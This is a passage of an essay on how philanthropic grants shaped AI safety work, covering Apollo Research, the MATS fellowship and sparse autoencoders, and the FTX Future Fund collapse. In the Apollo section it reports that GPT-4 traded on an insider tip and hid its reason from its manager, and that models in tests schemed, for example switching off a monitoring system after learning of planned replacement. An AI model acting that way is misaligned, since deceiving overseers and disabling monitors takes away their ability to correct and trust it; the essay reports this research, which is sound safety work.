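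These other funders also thought Apollo promising, but they might not have replaced Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million. Regrantors typically have small budgets, and most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are far smaller than $1.5 million. Without Open Philanthropy, Apollo would most likely have been smaller and had less time to try things out.

### From interpretability to tests for deception

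| Date | Money | Results and events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | Founders announce Apollo |
| June 2023 | $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy | |
| November 2023 | | Demonstration of deception by a trading agent |
| May 2024 | $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy | Local Interaction Basis, an interpretability method |
| December 2024 | | Study of scheming in six models |
| January 2025 | | New interpretability method and survey of open problems |
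| September 2025 | | Study with OpenAI of training against scheming |
| January 2026 | Investors' money, amount not announced | Apollo becomes a company |

Unlike METR, Apollo received funding before it had results. Its first widely noticed experiment came about five months after Open Philanthropy's grant. Apollo's researchers had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm, put it under pressure to make money, and sent it an insider tip about a merger that it could not legally use. The model often traded on the tip and then hid its reason from its manager. Apollo presented the results at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023.

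In May 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Apollo a second grant and described it as an organisation that develops evaluations, with a focus on capability evaluations, interpretability and governance. The description from a year earlier had put interpretability first. The grant was for general support and didn't require Apollo to change its subject, so the new wording more likely reflects a change Apollo had already made.

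Interpretability was still a large part of Apollo's work. That same month, Apollo published a method called the Local Interaction Basis. AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* lists 11 authors for the paper, including Hobbhahn. The method re-describes a network's activity in a way meant to omit whatever has no effect on the output and limit the connections between the remaining parts. It worked better than a standard statistical technique on small networks but brought no substantial improvement on language models.

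In 2024 OpenAI had Apollo test its o1 model for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developers or users want. That December, Apollo published a study of six models from several companies. In a typical test, Apollo gave the model a goal and then let it find a document saying that its developers planned to replace it or wanted something different. The model had a chance to act on this, for example by switching off a monitoring system, and Apollo then asked it what it had done. Five of the six models schemed in at least one test.

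Those tests created situations in which scheming would be useful, and some included an instruction to pursue the goal at all costs. They showed that the models could scheme, not that they often would in normal use. But the findings were much easier to explain to a politician or a company executive than a new way to describe a network's activity was.

In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to detect when the model was being deceptive. In their tests, it caught more than 95% of deceptive answers and raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations, but the researchers thought it was not good enough to rely on as a defence. The project was close to the combination of interpretability and evaluation that Open Philanthropy had paid for in 2023.

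### Where the interpretability researchers went

In January 2025 Apollo still had a strong interpretability group. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed what the field did not yet know how to do. Six of its authors, including the first two, listed Apollo as their employer. Four days before the survey came out, Sharkey had posted a new method that splits a network's parameters, instead of its activity, into simpler parts.

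Sharkey soon left for Goodfire, the venture-funded interpretability company. LessWrong's *Lee Sharkey* places him at Goodfire's London office. His Apollo colleagues Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun also went to Goodfire, while another former colleague, Jake Mendel, joined Open Philanthropy. Stefan Heimersheim was still publishing with Apollo that spring, when his post on detecting particular properties of a model's activity word by word appeared on LessWrong.

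The researchers continued this work after they moved. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* says that Sharkey's team has worked on several versions of the method for splitting up parameters, including the one he posted while at Apollo. Open Philanthropy's money therefore helped start research that investors now pay for. If Sharkey would have developed the method anyway at Conjecture or Goodfire, the grants only changed when and where he did it. But Goodfire did not exist until 2024, so it could not have employed him instead of Apollo for at least the first year.

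These departures also make Apollo's change of direction hard to explain. Managers may have chosen to concentrate on scheming, after which the interpretability researchers left. Or the researchers may have found a better-funded place for their work, leaving behind an organisation that did mostly evaluations. Both may be true. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have caused the change, because Apollo published its scheming study before Open Philanthropy opened its 2025 call, which strongly favoured research on misbehaviour.

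### Apollo becomes a company

Until January 2026 Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that receives and manages money for a project. It then became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its owners but must by law also consider a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said the main reason was growing demand for its research and evaluations, which a non-profit would find hard to meet at scale.

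Apollo also wanted to sell software. A separate product team would build tools to monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents. 50Y led a first investment round to fund this. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, which later joined Goodfire's $150 million round. Apollo did not announce how much it had raised or how much its clients pay, so outsiders can't tell how much it now depends on investors and clients. Philanthropists still fund its governance work and some of its research.

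Open Philanthropy's two listed grants to Apollo total $3,714,180, all for a non-profit project. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the company wanted to take over, then paid the non-profit that amount. The non-profit intends to spend its remaining money on the original mission. The payment answers the complaint that investors received the research for free, but philanthropists also paid to build Apollo's reputation and experienced team, which are harder to value.

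Apollo says it had always told its funders that it might become a company, and that it mentioned the possibility publicly in 2023. Open Philanthropy therefore had reason to expect the change when it made both grants. It was funding Apollo to make AI safer, so whether it lost anything depends on what the company does now.

Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving two board seats, the third and the sixth, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher well known for his warnings about AI. The board had only three seats at the time of the change, so the other two directors could outvote him, but the seat gives him a useful official position from which to object.

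Apollo's new form creates conflicts of interest that METR avoids, since Apollo may test a company's model while hoping to sell that company a monitoring tool. In September 2026 Apollo argued that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and two months later OpenAI agreed to let an Apollo team in. Apollo had a commercial interest in that argument. But METR, which charges nothing, had said in January 2025 that testing models just before release was not enough, so the argument does not depend on Apollo's motives.

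### What would have happened without the grants

METR would probably still exist in much the same form without Open Philanthropy's funding. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants helped ARC while it was setting up the evaluations team, and without them ARC might have had to hire more slowly. But another funder gave almost as much to the team alone, and METR's $17 million came through the Audacious Project.

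The difference would have been much larger if no philanthropist had supported METR. Barnes could have tested models as an employee of OpenAI or the British government, but a company would probably not have let her publish comparisons with its rivals' models, and the government had no institute for this work until 2023. Philanthropy let METR evaluate companies' models without taking their money. If it had charged for its work, it would have had the same conflicts of interest that Apollo has now.

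Apollo depended more on Open Philanthropy in particular. In mid-2023 hardly anyone paid for scheming tests, so a new group specialising in them could not have survived on fees. Investors arrived two and a half years later, after Apollo had tested several companies' models and published its results. Their interest in 2026 is weak evidence that they would have invested in 2023.

Irregular, a security company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, raised money from investors instead. It tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, more than 20 times the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo.

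Irregular's growth suggests that commercial money could have supported at least some dangerous-capability testing. But Irregular could sell its understanding of AI-assisted attacks to companies that already spent a lot on protection against hackers, whereas nobody had a budget for finding out whether a model was secretly working against its developers. Philanthropic money was therefore probably less important for tests of hacking than for tests of autonomy and deception, for which customers appeared later.

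The timing of Apollo's first grant may have mattered as much as its size. Apollo received the grant about five months before the November 2023 summit, where it showed government officials a model breaking the law and lying about it. If raising the money had taken another six months, Apollo would probably have made a similar discovery eventually, but it would have missed the summit.

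## The MATS fellowship and the sparse autoencoder boom

MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months. Many of its fellows in 2023 and 2024 worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. An unfinished report described the method in December 2022, and by 2024 it had become the most popular technique in interpretability. Philanthropists funded the fellows, while AI companies paid for the largest experiments and employed some of the mentors.

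### The grant that came before MATS

Berger dates Open Philanthropy's support for MATS to a $250,000 grant in 2019. He probably means the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, from December of that year. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction", wanted the money for student research and a speaker series. The grant description doesn't mention AI.

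Some evidence suggests that this is the right grant. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* copies the record of a later $1.5 million grant to the group that started MATS, and that record refers to the December 2019 grant. Open Philanthropy also gave $250,000 to hire engineers for a research centre at Berkeley, but that grant had no connection with Stanford.

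If so, Open Philanthropy was funding student education in 2019 about catastrophes in general and did not foresee MATS. People around that programme later had the idea of training alignment researchers. This supports Berger's view that small, flexible grants can have unexpected results, but it is weaker evidence that the funder saw early what AI safety would need.

The first grants that name MATS came two years later. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists $195,000 for a two-month programme for students to research alignment under a mentor. The grants then grew quickly, starting with about $1 million for the second cohort, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

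Some of the money went through other organisations. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records three grants to AI Safety Support, a charity that paid stipends to fellows. The company Conjecture received grants to host fellows in London, including the one in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists two later grants for the sixth and seventh cohorts. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave MATS $23.6 million for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*.

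| Purpose | Date | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | November 2021 | $195,000 | Good Ventures |
| Second cohort | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| Third cohort, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| Third cohort, AI Safety Support | November 2022 | $1,538,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Extension in London, Conjecture | Not given | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
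| Further support, Conjecture | April 2023 | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth cohort, AI Safety Support | Not given | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth cohort, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Not given | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts | May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
| Research costs, winter 2024–25 | Not given | $2,321,550 | Open Philanthropy |
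| General support over two years | May 2025 | $23,648,000 | Longterm Wiki |

The table omits Open Philanthropy's November 2023 support for MATS. The grants listed before the last row total about $11.9 million, roughly what the 2025 grant provides in one year. The sparse autoencoder boom therefore happened while MATS was still fairly cheap to run.

### How fellows get in and what they cost

MATS chooses its mentors before it chooses its fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, describe how this worked for the fifth cohort, which had 63 fellows:

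1. Researchers who wanted to be mentors filled in a form. MATS judged how much their research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, asked experts about them, and gave each successful mentor a number of places.
2. Applicants usually had to answer hard questions or complete tasks that the mentors had set. Of 429 applicants, 15% got in, but the rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor.
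3. Fellows did research with their mentor for ten weeks, mostly in Berkeley. They received $30 an hour, as well as housing and office space.
4. Those who wanted to continue could apply for an extension of about four months in Berkeley or London. Most needed a new grant for this, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 who asked it.

Neel Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, added another stage in which 30 people trained online for a month and finished with a short research project. He then took ten of them as fellows.

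Manifund's *MATS Funding* gives MATS's own estimate that a fellow costs about $35,000, excluding staff time. Open Philanthropy's four grants for the fourth cohort come to about $28,000 for each of its roughly 60 fellows, so Open Philanthropy probably paid most of the cohort's costs.

Some fellows may not have needed the stipend. When MATS asked former fellows for the lowest pay they would have accepted, the average answer was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part without pay. MATS cut its rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more fellows. But the survey could not reach people who had stayed away because the pay was too low, and the former fellows already knew how much they had gained from the programme when they answered.

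Rocket and colleagues also asked the fifth cohort what they would have done that winter without MATS. About 24% would have researched alignment on their own and 13% with another mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. So over a third would probably have done some alignment research anyway, though MATS may have helped them do it better.

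The programme also took experienced researchers' time. In one survey, 74% of the mentors who responded said they would otherwise have spent that time on their projects outside MATS. A full estimate of what MATS added to AI safety would have to subtract the research these mentors gave up.

### What happened to the fellows

MATS collected nearly all the available figures on its former fellows, including the 80% employment figure that Coefficient Giving repeats. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of the 36 fellows in the extension had published something, which could be a forum post or code. In the discussion below the retrospective, MATS said only 3.7% of those it surveyed were working to make AI more capable.

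These are good results, but they don't show how much MATS changed anyone's career. The programme rejected most applicants and chose people who already seemed likely to become researchers. By 2026 it was admitting 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS says the applicants it narrowly rejects are generally quite talented, so their careers would be a much better comparison than those of the average applicant.

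Mentors' opinions have a similar problem. They thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year, but some of those fellows could presumably have got one before the fellowship.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. According to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, each concept has a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap, which works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

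A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version with two steps and a score that training tries to reduce:

encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)

decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the list of activations, and each row of M is the direction of one possible concept, which researchers call a feature. The encoder measures how strongly x points in each direction, adds an adjustment b, and uses ReLU to change negative results to zero. The result, c, gives the strength of each feature. The decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activations as x̂.

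The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by α, a number the researcher picks. This penalty discourages using many features at once.

Imagine a model with only two neurons that has to represent three concepts:

- cats: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.6, 0.8)
- cooking: (−0.6, −0.8)

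A text about cats produces the activations (2, 0). With b set to zero, the encoder calculates 2 for cats, −1.2 for law and −1.2 for cooking, and then replaces the negative numbers with zero. That leaves (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the cat direction by 2 and gets back exactly (2, 0). If α is 0.1, the loss is

0 + 0.1 × (2 + 0 + 0) = 0.2.

The strengths (3.2, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, because the law and cooking directions partly cancel the extra cat strength. But their penalty would be 0.1 × 5.2 = 0.52, which is higher than the penalty for the simpler and more accurate description, in which the text is only about cats.

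The method is less accurate when concepts occur together. A text about both cats and law, each with a strength of 2, gives the activations (0.8, 1.6). The encoder picks the right two concepts but gives each a strength of only 0.8, so the decoder can't rebuild the original. The penalty also causes a small bias even in the easy case. A cat strength of 1.95 would give a loss of 0.1975, slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct answer, so training tends to make features look weaker than they are.

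A sparse autoencoder starts with random directions, and training adjusts them over millions of examples. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on between 5 million and 50 million lists of activations from small language models, and a training run took less than an hour on a single graphics chip. So a fellow with a small computing budget could train one and have results the same day.

To work out what each feature meant, the researchers used a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and wrote a description of it. A second model, which saw only the description, then predicted where the feature would be active in other passages. Predictions based on the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" had a correlation of 0.55 with the feature's real activity. For another feature, described as "actions performed by a subject or object",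 the correlation was −0.11, so the description didn't help predict the feature's activity.

### The same idea at Conjecture, at MATS and at Anthropic

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is much older than the boom. Neuroscientists used similar methods to study vision in the 1990s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied one of these methods to a language model in 2021. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* listed the approach as one of three ways to deal with overlapping concepts.

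Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried it in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated data from known directions and were slightly surprised to find that an autoencoder could recover those directions. Their results on a real language model were less clear, and they published early so that others could continue the work.

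Conjecture was a company, so neither Anthropic's theory nor this first test depended on a fellowship. The project then slowed. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, posted in 2023, the researchers called their progress "very small and scrappy" and said they had had little time for it. Conjecture's code was private, but outsiders wrote their own version and released it for free. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* describes that work and says Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also repeated the experiment.

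In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues showed that GPT-4's descriptions fitted their autoencoder's features better than they fitted single neurons or the results of older methods, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The researchers could also use the features to change a chosen behaviour with fewer edits to the model. But the autoencoder lost a lot of information. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

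Philanthropists paid for much of this work. According to the acknowledgements, the Long-Term Future Fund supported Logan Riggs and an Open Philanthropy grant supported Robert Huben. MATS supported Hoagy Cunningham with money from AI Safety Support. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Companies also helped. CoreWeave provided computing, and OpenAI gave free use of its models for the scoring.

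*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's version, came out on 4 October. Every author worked for the company. They studied a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion lists of activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's group. The main autoencoder split the 512 neurons into 4,096 features, and the largest split them into 131,072.

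Anthropic had first tried to build models in which concepts didn't overlap, but gave up because single neurons still responded to unrelated things. It chose sparse autoencoders over stronger mathematical methods partly because they could handle huge amounts of data. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that Conjecture's report and Cunningham's paper had investigated the approach independently.

### The boom of 2024

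| Month | Work | What was new | Who paid the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Joseph Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 | Free autoencoders for every layer of a small model | MATS, Manifund regrants and Lightspeed Grants |
| March | *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Showed how features affect one another | Mostly universities; Open Philanthropy also supported David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov |
| April | Gated autoencoders | Reduced the bias towards weak features | Google DeepMind |
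| May | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| June | *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* | 16 million features from GPT-4, with a fixed limit on active features instead of the penalty | OpenAI |
| June | *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* | Used features to imitate a layer's computation | MATS for the fellows; Google DeepMind for Nanda |
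| July | Gemma Scope | More than 400 free autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models | Google DeepMind |
| September | *A Is for Absorption* | Described a common fault in the features | LASR Labs, a London fellowship |
| December | BatchTopK autoencoders | Applied the limit on active features to a whole batch of activations, so that some could use more features than others | MATS for the fellows; Google DeepMind for Nanda |

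Only Anthropic and OpenAI could have produced the results for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because outsiders had no access to the models' activations. Anthropic's researchers used one of the features they found to make Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer, which gave the method a lot of publicity.

Grants mattered more for the tools. Bloom was a fellow in Nanda's group. His training code, which first had MATS in its name, became SAELens, a free library that many researchers used to train and study autoencoders. Johnny Lin's website Neuronpedia, which also depended on grants, let people look up a feature and see which texts activated it. DeepMind used Neuronpedia to display the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, so in this case philanthropy made a company's release more useful.

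DeepMind also helped the fellows by releasing Gemma Scope, which meant they no longer had to train their own autoencoders for a fairly modern model. Some philanthropic grants were tiny by comparison. Longterm Wiki lists one of about $4,000 through Manifund in May 2024 for Tom McGrath, later Goodfire's chief scientist, to train autoencoders that anyone could use.

### What the fellowships added

Fellowships did not start the boom, since Anthropic had suggested the approach in 2022 and Conjecture had tested it. Anthropic's October 2023 paper came out only weeks after Cunningham's, too soon for anyone to have trained and analysed so many autoencoders on 8 billion examples in response. Without philanthropic money, researchers would have learned about the method at almost the same time, but they would have had less to build on, because Cunningham's group released its code and worked on language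 models that anyone could download.

The evidence that fellowships increased the amount of research is much stronger. In the winter of 2023–24, 37% of the fellows' final talks at MATS were about mechanistic interpretability. If each fellow gave one talk, about 23 of them worked on it. Anthropic estimated that the field had about 50 full-time positions worldwide, so the cohort temporarily increased the number of researchers by almost half.

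The increase over a whole year was smaller. Those 23 fellows did about four and a half person-years of work in ten weeks. If the same share of the 36 people in the extension worked on mechanistic interpretability, they added about four more. Over a third of fellows said they would have researched alignment anyway, which leaves five or six person-years of extra work from one cohort. This rough estimate includes interpretability projects that didn't use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's team of 17 did about three times as much work in a year, with far more computing power and experience.

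Mentors at companies also influenced what the fellows worked on. MATS let mentors choose fellows for their own projects, and judging by its figures, about a third of the fifth cohort worked with someone at a company that builds large AI models. Philanthropists paid Nanda's fellows to work on improving sparse autoencoders, a problem that his current and former employers, DeepMind and Anthropic, were already studying.

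Ideas moved from MATS fellows to the companies as well as in the other direction. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski worked with Nanda on transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations at one point. In March 2025 Anthropic used a more elaborate kind of transcoder to trace how its models plan rhymes and do arithmetic. Anthropic had experimented with similar ideas itself, so the method did not come from the fellows alone.

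One mentor told MATS that a project on measuring interpretability methods was "getting done, and it otherwise wouldn't have", which probably best describes what the fellowships did. Companies and their former employees had mostly chosen the research direction, and MATS supplied people to pursue it further and publish the results.

### The disappointments of 2025

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained language models with autoencoders for networks whose parameters were random. The usual measures of quality were broadly similar for both. Random networks still pass on some information about the words they receive, so interpretable features are not surprising there. But the similar scores meant that a good score was not enough to show that an autoencoder's features reflected what the model had learned.

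Researchers had also noticed problems with individual features. *A Is for Absorption*, by David Chanin and colleagues, looked for features that recognise the first letter of a word. A feature for words starting with S might miss "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed that information. Anyone who relied on the first feature to detect every word starting with S would miss such words without warning.

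In February 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran a more practical test. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to use a model's activations to answer questions about a text. On 113 datasets, probes that used features from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. The researchers also tried conditions that should have favoured the features, such as very few examples or many wrong labels.

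In March DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect users with harmful intentions, and an ordinary probe worked better than one built on an autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. Training the autoencoder on conversations helped but didn't close the gap. Nanda, who had mentored many of the fellows working on the method, co-wrote the announcement.

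The DeepMind team still thought the method could help researchers explore a model when they didn't know what to look for. In December 2025, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. Anthropic also kept the basic idea of describing a model with a small number of active features in its work on transcoders.

Researchers were still publishing on sparse autoencoders in 2026. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) calls them "a scalable method" for breaking activations into features. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tries to make the autoencoders more reliable. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) studies features through the model's parameters. A critical survey from October, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), examines whether the features the method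 finds are real and useful.

Some of the work the survey cites is about search engines, choosing training data and differences between languages. AI safety funders have little reason to pay for most of this. The method had therefore become an ordinary research tool that would probably survive without their funding, even though it had disappointed many of the people who first made it popular.

### Whether newcomers followed the crowd

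MATS worried about funding too much of the same research. It had about 60 fellows at a time in a field of about 500 technical researchers, and Rocket and colleagues wrote that supporting too many mentors of one kind might accidentally steer the whole field. In that cohort, 52% of the final talks were about some kind of interpretability. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to include less of it in the next programme and more work on evaluations and on overseeing and controlling AI systems.

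The fellows had good reasons to choose sparse autoencoders even if they didn't think the method was the best way to make AI safe. They had ten weeks to finish a project, and a first autoencoder took less than an hour to train. Over 60% said at the end of the fellowship that their publication record was an obstacle to their career, and it was easier to publish an improvement to a popular method than to invent a new one. Nanda recommended Anthropic and DeepMind as employers for fellows in interpretability, and both were using sparse autoencoders at the time.

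One commenter who worked in AI policy argued that MATS was partly responsible for what its fellows were interested in, because it chose both the fellows and their mentors. MATS replied that it had tried to recruit more policy mentors, but few had been willing. This is a fair answer about policy, but it doesn't explain why so many technical places went to interpretability.

On the other hand, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all invested heavily in sparse autoencoders in 2024, and none of them needed a grant. If experienced researchers at these companies made the same choice, the fellows may simply have been responding to the same promising results. The companies may also have been copying one another, but philanthropists did not cause that.

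The fellowships brought many people to sparse autoencoders, and some of them fairly quickly found the method's faults and showed that it was less useful than people had hoped. *A Is for Absorption* came from LASR Labs, another fellowship that Berger lists among those Open Philanthropy funds, and the probing study began as a short project in Nanda's training for MATS.

Fewer people could probably have learned this. Companies were already studying sparse autoencoders with more money and better access to large models, so an extra fellow working on them added less than one working on something the companies neglected. MATS could have moved some of its places to other research before the winter of 2023–24 by choosing different mentors, since fellows' projects depended on which mentors were available.

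## The FTX Future Fund collapse as a natural experiment

The FTX Future Fund's collapse might show how much grants matter, but we can learn very little from it about evaluations and interpretability in particular. The fund promised about $32 million to AI safety in 2022 and then closed within days because of fraud at the company that financed it. Its grantees had done nothing to cause this, so the collapse is a possible *natural experiment*, meaning an outside event that changes funding for some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to the promise of their work.

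### Nine months of grants

The fund opened at the end of February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who had helped run Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment research, was on its small team. By June the team had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported. It used three methods:

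- **Regranting.** More than 100 people received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to give away. They made 168 grants, worth $31 million.
- **An open call.** More than 1,700 people and groups applied within three weeks, and 69 of them received about $26 million.
- **Staff choices.** The team picked 25 projects itself and gave them $73 million.

AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants but only $20 million of the money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76. The non-profit Ought received a quarter of the AI total in a single $5 million grant for Elicit, an AI research assistant.

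The estimate of $32 million for AI safety dates from August, so it should be higher than the June figure. By 1 September the staff had committed $160 million and the regrantors $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). (Fortune (2022) gave the total as $160 million, which seems to leave out the regrantors.) If AI's share had stayed the same since June, it would have come to

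$210 million × 20/132 ≈ $32 million.

The New York Times counted $30 million for AI safety, a figure *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeats. So $32 million is a reasonable estimate of what the fund promised, but grantees received less.

Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the Future Fund team resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team told grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments.

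### Unspent, spent and unpaid grants

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was then setting up the evaluations team that became METR, had received $1.25 million and still had most of it. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside until it could return it. ARC called the decision particularly easy because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 it had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

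Lightcone Infrastructure was in a much worse position. It runs the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and ran offices for people in the field. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, says it received about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX went bankrupt. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter. It offered a large part of its remaining assets to the FTX estate, which recovers money for creditors. The estate rejected the offer and sued.

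Other grantees never received their money. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had promised him $158,000 but had not paid it by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left the next day because he couldn't find any.

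Redwood Research also lost several million dollars that the fund had promised but not paid. It could continue because Open Philanthropy, already its main funder, had given it more than $10 million that August.

### The estate asks for the money back

Under American bankruptcy law, creditors may be able to recover payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed. For FTX, that period began on about 13 August 2022. Earlier payments were also at risk, since the estate's claim against Lightcone covered payments going back to March.

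Several institutions returned FTX money or promised to. The University of Toronto told The Logic that it was returning a grant of nearly $500,000 in full. Stanford promised to return more than $5.5 million, but Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M* says most of it was for pandemic research. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, through which Open Philanthropy had paid for much of MATS, returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

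Repayment terms varied. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had forwarded a $1.5 million grant that came from FTX through another organisation. The two organisations each agreed to repay half, minus costs, and GiveWell's share was $625,000.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked the court for a subpoena for details of the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The $6.5 million is about a fifth of the fund's estimated total AI safety commitments, so this one organisation's outcome could greatly affect any average weighted by grant size.

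The estate's lawyers began with the largest gifts. Cleary (2024), the court-appointed examiner, wrote in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* that the lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies and had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing. They had also concluded that pursuing the smallest gifts would cost more than they could recover. Still, some people with grants below $50,000 received demand letters, and few could be sure of keeping their money until the main American deadline for claims passed in November 2024.

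### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy was the only donor to AI safety large enough to replace much of the lost funding. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse* claims that Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees, although the site's own check found only partial support for this. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, also offered grants of less than $10,000 to people who needed urgent help.

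But Open Philanthropy also became more selective. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote in November 2022 that it would have to raise its bar for funding projects meant to improve the long-term future, including AI safety, because it now had more of them to choose from. It paused most new commitments to such projects. In January 2023 Karnofsky ended the pause and set a higher bar.

Open Philanthropy may have replaced FTX's grant to ARC. Its second grant to ARC came in the same month as FTX's bankruptcy and was for exactly the amount FTX had given. This could be a coincidence, because Open Philanthropy was already supporting ARC and does not mention FTX in its description of the grant. If the grant was a replacement, ARC lost no money overall.

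Lightcone got less help. Open Philanthropy had already given it $4.5 million in September 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*. After the collapse, Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the other fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. Open Philanthropy lists another $2.96 million for Lightcone in 2023, including a $370,000 "exit grant" to end its support for work other than LessWrong and new projects.

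There is little sign that Open Philanthropy increased its total spending to make up for the loss. In the October 2024 count of its public grants, technical safety giving outside evaluations fell from 2022 to 2023, and it was nearly the same in both years if awards from the 2021 alignment call are excluded. The comparison is rough because Open Philanthropy may have made some emergency grants in the last weeks of 2022, but it suggests that the money it gave FTX's grantees would mostly have gone to other applicants otherwise.

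### Whom to compare with whom

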